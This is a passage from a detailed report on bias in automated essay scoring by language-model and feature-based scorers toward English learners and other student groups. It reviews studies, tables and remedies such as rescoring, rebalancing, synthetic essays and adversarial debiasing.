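| German | 61.2% | 85.6% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | 79.3% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 79.8% | +0.29 | 13 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 75.1% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 74.4% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | 70.6% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 68.6% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 57.5% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 59.3% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 51.6% | −0.34 | 50 |
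| Korean | 23.0% | 57.7% | −0.34 | 56 |

The order of the languages was almost the same in all three bands. Speakers of the four European languages averaged 0.21 points more than speakers of the three East Asian languages in the low band, 0.33 more in the medium band and 0.30 more in the high band.

Gemma moved 44% of the East Asian writers' high-band essays down a band, compared with 21% of the European writers'. It moved 52% of the European writers' low-band essays up, compared with 34% of the East Asian writers'. These differences nearly cancel out in overall accuracy. Gemma agreed with the raters on 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays and 76.5% of German speakers', so someone who looked only at agreement would think it served Japanese speakers slightly better.

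### Better essays or biased scores

Gayed gives two possible explanations. The European writers' essays may have been better than the East Asian writers' essays in the same band, and Gemma's scores reflected a difference that three broad bands conceal. Or traces of the first language, such as typical errors or ways of organizing an argument, may have affected Gemma's scores more than they should have.

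The table gives some support to the first explanation. Groups with more high-band essays should also have better essays within each band, and the offsets have a correlation of 0.94 with the high-band shares. But a scorer that pulled each group toward its own average would produce the same pattern.

By a rough calculation, the breadth of the bands can explain less than half of Gemma's gaps of 0.33 and 0.30 points. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both regions, the shares of essays in the three bands imply that European writers average about 0.45 points higher overall and about 0.13 points higher among essays in the same medium or high band.

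Rater error would add to the difference, because some essays are in the wrong band. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.8, a scorer that gave every essay its true score would show a gap of about:

0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.19 points

That leaves 0.11 to 0.14 points unexplained. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so this isn't proof of bias, but it suggests that better essays account for only part of the gap.

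Gayed also tested whether the number of training essays from each language group explained the offsets. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the two groups' offsets had opposite signs. Chinese speakers wrote the most training essays, 83, and had a negative offset. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43, which was not statistically significant.

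This makes it unlikely that Gemma scored some groups lower because it had seen too few of their essays, but it doesn't rule out that Gemma learned each group's average from the training scores. Korean speakers in TOEFL11 have lower average scores than Spanish speakers. If the same was true in the training set, a model that pulled each group toward its average would make errors in opposite directions for the two groups, even with equal numbers of essays. Checking the average training score for each language would be a better test. Gayed says that distinguishing real differences from bias would require the original half-point ETS scores, which are not public, or a second independent rating of some of the essays.

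The overall difference between machine and human scores suggests a milder bias. If the three bands count as 0, 1 and 2, Gayed's figures imply that Gemma scored German speakers at most 0.09 standard deviations above the raters, and Japanese speakers between 0.09 below and 0.07 above. Both differences are within ETS's limit of 0.10, although the two groups' offsets are 0.89 apart. The difference was between −0.22 and zero for Chinese speakers and between −0.20 and +0.02 for Korean speakers, so Gemma may have underrated both groups by more than the limit.

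### Different scorers favor different languages

Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on four of the same languages. Gayed reports that they used 220 TOEFL11 essays each from Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model scored all four groups higher than the human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardized mean difference of 0.29. Broad bands can't easily explain that figure, because it compares the model's average with the raters' average for the whole group, and an accurate scorer would match the raters however wide the bands were.

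Gayed takes the German result as a sign that the effect comes from the writing and not from one particular model. But the two results are not fully independent, because both come from TOEFL11 and share any quirks in its human scores. Liu, Qi and Lu trained their model on 2,640 essays from the same collection, written on the same eight tasks by speakers of the same four languages, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn what scores each group usually got. Their test set included only four low-scoring essays by German speakers, and the model put all four in the medium band.

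e-rater's errors often went in the opposite direction from Gemma's:

| First language | e-rater on the TOEFL, compared with human raters | Gemma, compared with other essays in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Higher | Lower |
| Korean | Higher | Lower |
| Hindi | Lower | Higher |
| Arabic | Lower | Lower |

The e-rater column shows overall differences, while the Gemma column shows differences within bands. E-rater scored Chinese speakers higher than the human raters did, but Gemma did not, even on the overall measure.

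Differences in how the scorers treat language errors may explain part of the contrast. e-rater penalized errors relatively lightly and gave generous scores to well-organized essays, which suits a coached writer with imperfect grammar. Language models may penalize errors more. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, presented in April 2026, compared Alibaba's Qwen model with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. Their overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen gave more weight to grammatical accuracy, vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in the best essays. The human raters tolerated minor errors and paid more attention to content and presentation. Because all the writers came from China, the study can't show whether Qwen would treat other first-language groups differently. If Gemma weights these features similarly,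 it would give lower scores to groups whose essays have strong content but more language errors.

An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias found in one scorer will appear in its replacement. If a testing company switched from e-rater to a fine-tuned language model but kept a correction that lowered Chinese speakers' scores, it could penalize them twice, once through the new model and once through the old correction.

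### When GPT-4o guesses who is a native speaker

If a model can tell that a writer isn't a native speaker, it may score the essay differently for that reason. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), who also compared nine scoring methods on PERSUADE 2.0, tested this with GPT-4o in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They used 5,592 essays on six tasks and asked the model to guess from each essay whether the student was a native speaker. They had it score the essays in a separate session so that the guess couldn't influence the score. "Non-native" again meant that the student was officially an English learner.

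GPT-4o labeled nearly every essay as written by a native or non-native speaker and was right about 82% of the time on average. But about 90% of the essays were by native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate. GPT-4o did better than that only on the task about distance learning, where it was right 86% of the time and 75% of the writers were native speakers. On the other five tasks, the error rates imply that at most one in five of the essays it labeled non-native were by English learners. Some of the rest may have been by former English learners, whom this data counts as native speakers.

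Yang and colleagues found that scoring bias between native and non-native writers was larger when GPT-4o had guessed correctly. They fitted a regression that predicts the scoring error from the student's status, whether the guess was right, and the combination of the two. Adding up its coefficients gives the average error for each kind of student, in points on the six-point scale:

| Student | GPT-4o's guess | All six tasks | Distance learning only |
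|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native (right) | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Non-native | Native or uncertain (wrong) | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Native | Non-native or uncertain (wrong) | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Non-native | Non-native (right) | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Across all six tasks, errors were 0.42 points larger for non-native students than for native students when GPT-4o correctly guessed whether the student was a native speaker, and 0.08 points smaller when it guessed wrong. But the distance learning results suggest that the student's actual status mattered less than how the essay looked. Errors were around one point for essays that GPT-4o took for non-native, whoever wrote them, and 0.6 to 0.7 points for those it took for native. The largest errors were for native students whose writing GPT-4o took for non-native.

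Essays that look non-native usually contain more language errors and probably get lower human scores. GPT-4o might misjudge weak or error-filled essays in general, without inferring anything about the writer's background. Grouping students by whether GPT-4o guessed their language background correctly makes this hard to detect. When the guess was right, the comparison is between native speakers whose essays look native and English learners whose essays don't. When it was wrong, the comparison is between native speakers with unusual English and English learners with fluent English, so the gap shrinks or reverses.

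The mix of essay tasks also inflates the overall result. English learners wrote two-thirds of their essays about distance learning, the task with the largest errors, while native speakers wrote 22% of theirs about it. Even if GPT-4o had treated the two groups identically on every task, this difference would have made English learners' errors about 0.23 points larger than native speakers', more than half of the 0.42-point gap. The other five tasks had between 26 and 60 English learners each. Splitting them by whether GPT-4o guessed correctly leaves very small groups, and the results for those tasks vary a lot.

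It is also unclear whether the larger errors hurt English learners. The regression gives negative average errors for some groups, so the sign must distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, but Yang and colleagues don't state which is positive. If they subtracted the human score from the machine score, as is usual, GPT-4o overrated the English learners it recognized, as would happen if it pulled low scores toward the middle. If they did the reverse, it underrated them. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o recognizes English learners and marks them down.

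### Prompted scorers on other tests

According to Yang and colleagues, Yancey and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate short essays by second-language writers and concluded that its bias didn't vary significantly by gender or first language. GPT-4 rated the essays on the CEFR scale, a European standard that divides language ability into six levels. The finding doesn't contradict the GPT-4o results, because the study compared second-language writers with one another and not with native speakers.

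ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang tested GPT-4o on 13,121 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, giving it the rubric but no scored examples. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o scored essays almost a point lower than human raters on average, and scored those by Asian American students about another quarter of a point lower. These results are by ethnicity, which is a poor guide to first language because many Asian American students are native English speakers.

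GPT-4o may have caused much of that extra loss by compressing the scale. The human raters gave Asian American students an average of 4.3, which was 0.6 above the overall average of 3.7. GPT-4o gave them 3.2, only 0.4 above its overall average of 2.8. A scorer that shrank every difference by a third would produce this result even if ethnicity did not affect its scoring. GPT-4o also gave a 6 to only three essays, while the raters gave a 6 to 732.

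The same compression would raise English learners' scores by about 0.22 points relative to other students, a third of the 0.66-point gap in human scores, but the strongest English learners would lose points.

Gemma 3 dates from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Gayed has published the fine-tuned version of Gemma, so researchers could compare a newer model with it on the same TOEFL11 essays. They would still need more fine-grained human scores to tell whether a score difference within a band was bias.

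## Correcting the training data and the human scores

A developer who finds that a scorer underrates English learners or poorer students can correct the human scores it learns from, collect more essays, rebalance the existing ones, or use a language model to write essays that fill the gaps. Correcting the scores should come first because the other three options rely on them. If raters gave English learners half a point too little, adding more of those students' essays would only reinforce the scorer's tendency to underrate them.

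### Repairing the human scores

*The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets* (Wind, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) notes that developers rarely check the quality of the ratings they train on. Its study of a large writing test suggests that scoring engines may reproduce raters' habits, such as severity (scoring harshly) and centrality (avoiding the ends of the scale). Human scores need more correction on some tasks than on others. *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (2023) contrasts a QWK of 0.88 between human scorers on reading questions from NAEP, the US national school assessment, with a kappa of 0.083 on open-ended math questions.

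Revising the rubric is often the cheapest fix. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric that gave a 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. Under the revised version, a response needed only the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement between raters by up to 30%. "Thorough" and "clearly" let raters reward fluent prose, so removing them may also help English learners, but the 30% figure measures only agreement. Test designers also need to check that the simpler rubric doesn't accept weaker answers.

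During training, scorers in Massachusetts first answer each test question themselves, then discuss its rubric and sample answers, according to the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education. Raters can still differ after training. Eckes analyzed the writing and speaking sections of the Test of German as a Foreign Language and found that raters were fairly consistent overall but differed strongly in severity.

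Differences in rater severity can create a gap between groups even if every rater treats all students alike. Suppose rater A scores the same essays 0.4 points lower than rater B does. If A scores 70% of the English learners' essays and 30% of the other students', perhaps because each rater works on a few school districts, the gap between the groups grows by 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16 points.

Developers can remove this effect without rescoring every essay. Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in testing, estimates each essay's quality and each rater's severity together. In the simplest version, the expected score is the essay's quality minus the rater's severity. Raters must score some of the same essays, or the model can't distinguish a harsh rater from one who was given weak essays. *Robust automated essay scoring method integrating deep neural networks*, a Japanese research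 project, trained automated scorers on the adjusted scores instead of the raw ones.

The simple model doesn't detect a rater who is harsh only on English learners. An auditor can find one by comparing each rater with colleagues who read the same essays, separately for each group. If rater C scores other students 0.1 points below colleagues but English learners 0.5 below, C takes an extra 0.4 points from English learners. Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment*, applied this kind of check to the raters of an English exam. The check requires more shared essays than a severity adjustment does. If the difference between two raters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.7, then 50 shared essays per group give a margin of error of about 0.27 points on the gap between groups, which is small enough to detect C's 0.4-point bias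 but not a 0.2-point bias. Eckes found no gender bias among the German test's raters as a group, but did not examine income or first language.

To detect a bias that all the raters share, a testing program needs essays that experts have already scored, which supervisors mix into the raters' normal work. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, recommends such essays as the best way to check accuracy. To reveal bias against English learners, the set has to include strong essays by them. In *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), an engineer on an automated essay scoring team proposed a more direct test: rewrite an essay in another group's style and see whether raters change the score. The tool the engineer imagined did not exist then. Language models can now do the rewriting, but someone still has to check that the content stays the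 same.

Measurement Incorporated notes that a program can maximize accuracy by having two raters score every response and resolving their disagreements. That doubles the reading, and for training a scorer it is often a poor use of the money. Suppose essays that look alike to the scorer differ in real quality with a variance of 0.3, and one rater's errors also have a variance of 0.3. With 200 readings to spend, the variance of the average score that the scorer learns for these essays is:

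- 200 essays scored once: (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 200 = 0.0030
- 100 essays scored twice: (0.3 + 0.15) ÷ 100 = 0.0045

Scoring more essays once gives a more precise estimate than scoring fewer essays twice. Second scores are worth paying for when essays are scarce, as strong essays by English learners are, and for the sample used to check the system. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) showed in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* that the quality of the human ratings in that sample strongly affects how good a system appears.

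The last repair is to rescore disputed essays. Dropping suspect essays helped in the Brazilian study by Amorim and colleagues, but it could also remove the few strong essays by English learners, which rescoring keeps. A developer with 3,000 scored essays might take the 300 on which the scorer and the rater differ most, add 150 chosen at random, and give them to two experienced raters who see neither earlier score, for a total of 900 readings. The random essays can reveal cases where the rater and the scorer agree on a score that is too low.

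As the Brazilian results showed, agreement with the original raters is a poor measure of whether these corrections worked. The developer should instead compare the repaired scores with expert scores, separately for each group. If English learners' scores are still as far below the experts' as before, the repair has made the raters more consistent but has not made them fairer to English learners.

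### Collecting more essays

Even when the human scores are sound, the scorer may have seen too few essays from some groups. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this on 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. For each question they fine-tuned BERT on four training sets: answers by English learners only, answers by other students only, the natural mix (about 15% English learners), and an equal mix. They cut all four sets to the number of answers available from English learners, so that only the mix differed. That number was about 30,000 for some questions, 1,000 for others and 200 for the rest.

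With 30,000 or 1,000 answers, the training mix made no significant difference to accuracy or to the gap between the groups' average scores. This suggests that bias shrinks with enough data, but the result for 1,000 answers is weaker than it sounds because the statistical test could never have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. The test compares the machine's gap with the raters' gap on each of five questions. If there were no real difference, all five would still differ in the same direction by chance with a probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625, which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

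The paper's abstract and methods section also disagree about how many questions were in each category. The abstract lists ten questions with about 30,000 English learner answers and six with about 200, while the methods section lists six with about 30,000 and ten with about 200. The methods section is probably right, because the smallest p-value in the results, 0.002, is for the questions with about 200 answers, and a p-value that small requires at least ten questions.

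The accuracy comparison is weak evidence about bias because Guo and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on all students together, and English learners wrote only about 15% of the test answers. A model that became 10 percentage points less accurate for English learners, and stayed equally accurate for everyone else, would lose only about 1.5 points overall.

The most useful answers to collect are strong ones by English learners. Typically, 3.76% of English learners' answers are strong, so finding 20 more means scoring about 530 of their answers, or about 3,750 randomly collected answers if the developer can't select English learners in advance. Scoring this many answers is expensive for a small testing program, and an earlier experiment on this test showed that adding real answers doesn't always help.

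To find more strong answers by English learners for raters to score, the developer can choose students who did well on the multiple-choice questions. Using the existing scorer to pick out promising answers would save money on raters, but it would miss the answers the scorer underrates. After retraining, the developer should calculate what share of the English learners' answers that raters gave the top score in the check sample also get the top score from the machine. If that share hasn't risen, a shortage of such answers in the training data probably wasn't the cause of the underrating.

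### Rebalancing the essays already collected

Rebalancing takes almost no work. The developer draws the same number of essays from each group, so a training set of 600 essays from four groups has 150 from each. But this means discarding essays from the larger groups.

Older evidence favors equal sampling. Zhang (2013), in *The Impact of Sampling Approach on Population Invariance in Automated Scoring*, trained ETS's feature-based e-rater on GRE essays and found that using equal numbers from each language group gave the most consistent scores across groups. Iverson (2017), in *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance*, simulated biased raters and found that two forms of equal sampling estimated students' ability better than simple random sampling.

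Fine-tuned scorers seem to gain less from rebalancing. Zhang, Johnson and Ruan (2024), in *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach*, fine-tuned BERT on 13 short science questions from a state test. They compared random training samples of about 1,000 answers with samples of about 550 that included equal numbers from four racial and ethnic groups. Rebalancing neither improved nor worsened fairness across the questions as a whole. With either kind of sample, the difference between machine and human scores for any group, after allowing for rater error, was mostly below 0.1 and always below 0.2. The balanced samples therefore achieved similar results with about half the data.

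Developers use a validation sample, separate from the training essays, to decide which version of a model to keep. In one arrangement in the same study, Zhang and colleagues cut this sample to about 140 answers so that its mix would match the test population. The machine's scores were then noticeably too high on four of the 13 questions, by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations. A larger validation sample worked better, even though its mix did not match the test population.

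In the study by Guo and colleagues, the clearest warning comes from the questions that had only about 200 answers from English learners. The table gives the median across those questions. The gap is the other students' average score minus the English learners' average score.

| Scores from | Accuracy | Gap between groups | p-value for the difference from the raters' gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | 0.490 | |
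| Model trained on the natural mix | 0.761 | 0.466 | 0.922 |
| Model trained on other students only | 0.743 | 0.431 | 0.131 |
| Model trained on an equal mix | 0.764 | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Model trained on English learners only | 0.539 | 0.143 | 0.002 |

The equal mix shrank the gap by about a quarter without reducing accuracy, but Guo and colleagues say they can't determine whether this reflects less bias or a side effect such as lower scores for the other students.

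The narrower gap is more likely the result of distortion. Rebalancing changes which answers the model trains on but not their scores, so it adds no information about whether raters were too harsh on English learners. It also leaves fewer examples of top answers, those scored 2, because other students write most of them. A model trained on few 2s will probably award fewer, and most of the lost 2s would come from the other students. The gap would then narrow without any English learner scoring higher. The model trained only on English learners had the smallest gap and by far the worst accuracy, which fits this account. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave every answer the same score.

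To tell whether closing the gap corrected the scores or distorted them, a developer can subtract the average human score from the average machine score for each group. If the gap closed because the other students lost points, the model has become harsher rather than fairer. If English learners gained points, the developer needs new scores from careful raters to determine whether the gains were deserved. When such evidence is unavailable, Guo and colleagues recommend training on enough data with the natural proportion of English learners.

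Leaving a group out altogether is worse. Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, trained scoring models on German secondary school essays from samples skewed toward students with higher or lower cognitive ability. They found no bias, but very low accuracy for students outside the training sample.

Zhang and colleagues suggest balancing the training data by both group and score. If every group has the same number of essays at each score, group membership no longer predicts the score, so a model that recognizes English learners' writing can't reduce its training error by scoring them lower. The method is again limited by the lack of strong answers from English learners. If 1,000 California answers include only five top-scoring ones by English learners, a balanced sample can hold only five answers per group at each of the three scores, or 5 × 2 × 3 = 30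 answers in total.

### Writing the missing answers with GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues designed a method called BRIDGE to fill this space with synthetic answers. It combines the content of strong answers by other students, which are plentiful, with the language of real English learners:

1. Take an answer by a student who isn't an English learner and who earned the top score.
2. Take a real answer by an English learner as a model of style.
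3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the first answer's scientific content in the second one's language patterns.
4. Run the result through a discriminator, a small model trained to tell students' answers from synthetic ones. Keep it only if the discriminator puts the probability that a real student wrote it above 0.6.
5. Label the answer as a top-scoring one by an English learner and add it to the training set.
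6. Retrain the scorer.

In an invented example, "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water" might become "Ice float because it is less dense than water." The science is still correct, and the scorer trains on an answer that has a top score despite the missing "s".

Wang and colleagues tried this on the five California questions on which BERT had widened the gap in top scores. They added 20 synthetic answers per question to the reduced training sets and compared this with adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners, 20 copies of answers already in the set, or 20 GPT-4o paraphrases of those answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the raters' gap in the share of top scores, averaged over ten training runs.

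| Question | Nothing added | BRIDGE | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 |

BRIDGE removed a little under half of the widening on average and left QWK almost unchanged. Copies and paraphrases didn't reduce it overall, presumably because they repeat the same few answers. On question 4 every method, including real answers, made the widening worse, so scarcity can't be the whole problem there.

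The results vary a lot from run to run. Wang and colleagues report significant reductions on questions 1 and 5, but the 0.85-point drop on question 5 is only about two standard errors and would fall just short of significance in a test that treated the runs as independent.

The filter also mattered more for some questions than for others. Without it, BRIDGE did almost as well on question 5 but barely reduced the widening on question 3, from 0.73 to 0.71 points. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4o had produced fewer good answers for question 3.

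### Does a rewritten answer still deserve its score?

BRIDGE gives each synthetic answer the top score without a rater reading it. If GPT-4o changed "less dense" to "less heavy", the scorer would learn to reward a scientific error for which real students lose credit. The discriminator might not catch the error, because it judges whether a student could have written the answer, not whether the science is right.

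The method assumes that an answer's content determines its score and that its language shows which group the writer belongs to. As support, Wang and colleagues report that their classifier can tell the two groups' answers apart even when the scores are equal. They reason that equal scores mean equal content, so the remaining difference must be style. But the test has only three possible scores, so answers with the same score can differ in quality. English learners' answers may be weaker on average than other answers with the same score, in which case the classifier is partly detecting content.

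Another reason for caution is that on question 5, BRIDGE cut the widening to 0.50 points, while real answers left it at 1.31. Wang and colleagues think synthetic answers are clearer training examples because they pair strong content with English learners' language in a controlled way. The scorer may also have learned to associate the language itself with top scores. The original training sets had only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners per question, so adding 20 changed the mix considerably.

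The measure of widening can't distinguish between these explanations. Among 1,000 English learners, it falls by one percentage point whether the model gives the top score to ten more answers that deserve it or to ten more that don't. Wang and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. A developer should, because a rise in undeserved top scores would mean that the scorer is favoring a style.

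Checking the labels would take little work. Two raters who don't know which answers are synthetic could score all 20 synthetic answers for a question in 40 readings, whereas finding 20 real ones takes more than 500 readings. Any answer that falls short of the top score could go back into the training set with the score the raters gave it.

Automatic labels are harder to justify in a writing test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that content and style may not be separable where expression is part of what the test measures, and they haven't tried the method on long essays. A rewritten Texas essay might keep its three points for ideas but should lose some of its two points for language conventions, so raters would have to score at least the language part again.

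### Synthetic essays at ETS

Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), researchers at ETS, tested synthetic data on full essays in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*. They used PERSUADE 2.0 and grouped students by race and ethnicity, not income or language. They showed GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays by students from one group, all with the same score. They then asked the model to infer the writers' race and write up to three new essays in the same style that would earn the same score.

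GPT-4 produced about 5,000 usable essays and GPT-4o about 5,500. The models guessed the right group for only about a third of them. GPT-4 leaned toward guessing Asian and GPT-4o toward guessing White, regardless of who had written the examples.

Badola and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTaV3 XSmall, on 10,875 student essays. They did this once without synthetic essays and four times with them, using essays with right guesses and essays with wrong guesses in separate runs. Each of those four runs added about 1,200 to 3,000 synthetic essays, none modeled on White students' writing. The table shows the standardized mean difference (SMD) for each group on 2,000 other essays. A positive value means the model scored the group higher than the raters did.

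| Essays added | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest | Overall QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.825 |
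| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.833 |

The synthetic essays made the scorer less lenient but no fairer between groups, although Badola and colleagues conclude that the essays can help reduce bias because the SMD fell for every group in every version. Without the added essays, the scorer overrated all five groups by almost the same amount. Adding them lowered every group's scores, including those of White students, and did not shrink the spread between groups. Subtracting the same amount from every score would have had much the same effect.

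The original leniency is a little odd, because a model trained to minimize squared error on a random sample should have an average error close to zero on similar essays, not 0.15 standard deviations. Badola and colleagues also used the same 2,000 essays to choose the best version of each model and to report its results, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new essays. The sample included only 98 essays by Asian students, so neither the small rise in the spread for GPT-4o nor the QWK gains of up to 0.007 are strong evidence of a real change.

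Here too, the requested score served as the label, and no rater checked it. The synthetic essays were shorter than the students' but usually had higher scores. GPT-4's essays averaged around 260 words, while the students' group averages ranged from 366 to 463. A scorer trained on the synthetic essays might learn to give less credit for length, but Badola and colleagues say they don't know why the results changed.

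PERSUADE 2.0 also records economic disadvantage and English learner status, so researchers could repeat the experiment for those groups. In the results by race, essays with a wrong guess worked about as well as those with a right one, so any benefit probably didn't come from imitating a group's writing. The models also had instructions to avoid informal language, which would have removed some features that distinguish the groups' writing.

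Synthetic essays are better suited to representing English learners than poorer students, because a classifier can often recognize English learners' answers, while poorer students' backgrounds are harder to detect in their writing. A language model asked to write like a student from a low-income family may well rely on stereotypes.

Strong essays by poorer students are also less scarce. If a scorer underrates these students because their essays are short, the main fix may be to train it on short essays that earned high scores. Those can come from students of any income, so a developer can find them without knowing anyone's background.

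## Changing the model, the instructions or the scores

A scorer trained on careful human scores and a good mix of essays can still give too much credit for length or pull strong English learners' scores toward the average. The developer then has to change the scorer's features, its training, its internal representation of an essay or the way its output becomes a reported score. With a prompted scorer, the developer can also change the instructions.

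### Dropping or capping features

Feature-based scorers are the easiest to change, because a developer can delete a measurement that isn't part of the construct. But deleting it may not remove its influence. When the developer refits the formula, features that correlate with the deleted one take over some of its weight:

new weight of vocabulary = old weight of vocabulary + weight of length × extra words per point of vocabulary

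Suppose a point on the vocabulary measure adds 0.5 to the score, each word adds 0.01, and students who are a point higher on vocabulary write 30 more words on average. A formula refitted without length gives vocabulary a weight of 0.5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.8. A student with a plain vocabulary then loses points because such students usually write less, even if that student wrote a long essay. The developer can avoid this by keeping length in the formula during fitting, then entering the same word count for every student when scoring.

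A milder change is to cap a feature, so that the formula counts words only up to a limit such as 400. Better-off students in PERSUADE 2.0 write longer essays, and with the invented weight of 0.01, the cap cuts their advantage from length from 0.83 points to 0.32. It also removes credit for ideas developed after the 400th word, and the scorer will probably agree less well with human raters, whose scores correlate strongly with length.

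Removing features to make a scorer fairer usually lowers its accuracy, as it did when Loukina and colleagues dropped the speech features that varied most by first language. Fine-tuned scorers have no list of features to edit, so developers have to change the training instead.

### Giving some essays more weight

Re-weighting makes errors on some training essays count more than errors on others. A common formula sets the weight of each combination of group and score so that the two become unrelated in the training data:

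weight = (share of essays from the group × share with the score) ÷ share with both

In this invented set of 1,000 essays, English learners wrote 100, and 200 essays earned the top score:

| Essays | Actual number | Number if group and score were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring, by English learners | 4 | 20 | 5.00 |
| Lower-scoring, by English learners | 96 | 80 | 0.83 |
| Top-scoring, by other students | 196 | 180 | 0.92 |
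| Lower-scoring, by other students | 704 | 720 | 1.02 |

Weighting serves the same purpose as balancing the training data by group and score, but it keeps every essay. However, when four essays are weighted to count as twenty, if a rater scored one of them too high, that error counts five times. Copying an essay has nearly the same effect as raising its weight. When Wang and colleagues added copies of top-scoring English learners' answers to their science data, the model widened the gap almost as much as before.

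Weighting essays in training can also shift everyone's scores. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ASAP 2.0. They gave rare scores more weight because 9,021 essays had a 3 and only 200 had a 6. The model gave all 14 student groups they examined a higher average than the raters did. Ch'ng and Chua attribute the rise to scores moving toward the average, but that would have lowered the scores of groups above the average. The weights are a likelier cause, although they didn't train an unweighted version for comparison.

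Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, compared re-weighting with other training methods on essays. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, another descendant of BERT, on a combination of ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Their main measure is the scorer's average error on native speakers' essays minus its average error on English learners' essays, counting only essays with human scores above 0.8. A positive gap means that the scorer underrates strong English learners relative to strong native speakers. The figures below are averages over three training runs:

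| Training method | QWK | Gap for high-scoring essays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Re-weighting | 0.732 | 0.094 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.701 | 0.071 |
| Contrastive, without matching essays by score | 0.739 | 0.081 |
| Contrastive, matched by score | 0.756 | 0.062 |

A gap of 0.103 is about half a point on a six-point scale. Re-weighting closed less than a tenth of it, but this was a poor test of the method. Fan and Yun multiplied the weight of every English learner's essay by about 6.5, which would balance the groups in ASAP 2.0 alone. English learners wrote about a third of the essays in the combined data, so a weight of around 2.1 would have balanced the groups there. At 6.5, their essays made up three-quarters of the training weight. Weak and strong essays by English learners also got the same extra weight, so strong essays remained as rare within the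 group as before.

### Training the scorer to hide the group

Adversarial debiasing adds a second network that tries to guess a student's group from the scorer's hidden state, the numbers behind its score. The second network trains to guess better. The scorer trains to reduce its own scoring error while making the second network's guesses worse:

scorer's objective = scoring error − λ × second network's guessing error

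The number λ sets how much the scorer gives up in accuracy to hide the group. If λ is 0, it trains normally.

This method can remove information about writing quality, because groups usually differ in average quality. Even a hidden state that encodes only quality reveals something about the group, so the scorer can reduce the second network's guesses to chance only by blurring quality. A developer can reduce this conflict by also giving the second network the human score. Blurring quality then no longer makes the guesses worse, because the second network already has that information.

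In Fan and Yun's test, adversarial training cut the gap by 31% but lowered QWK from 0.728 to 0.701. They tried only one value of λ, 0.1. They cite Yang and colleagues' comparison of nine scoring methods as evidence that adversarial training makes essay scoring less accurate, but that study tested no remedies. Fan and Yun's only evidence from essays is therefore their own three runs.

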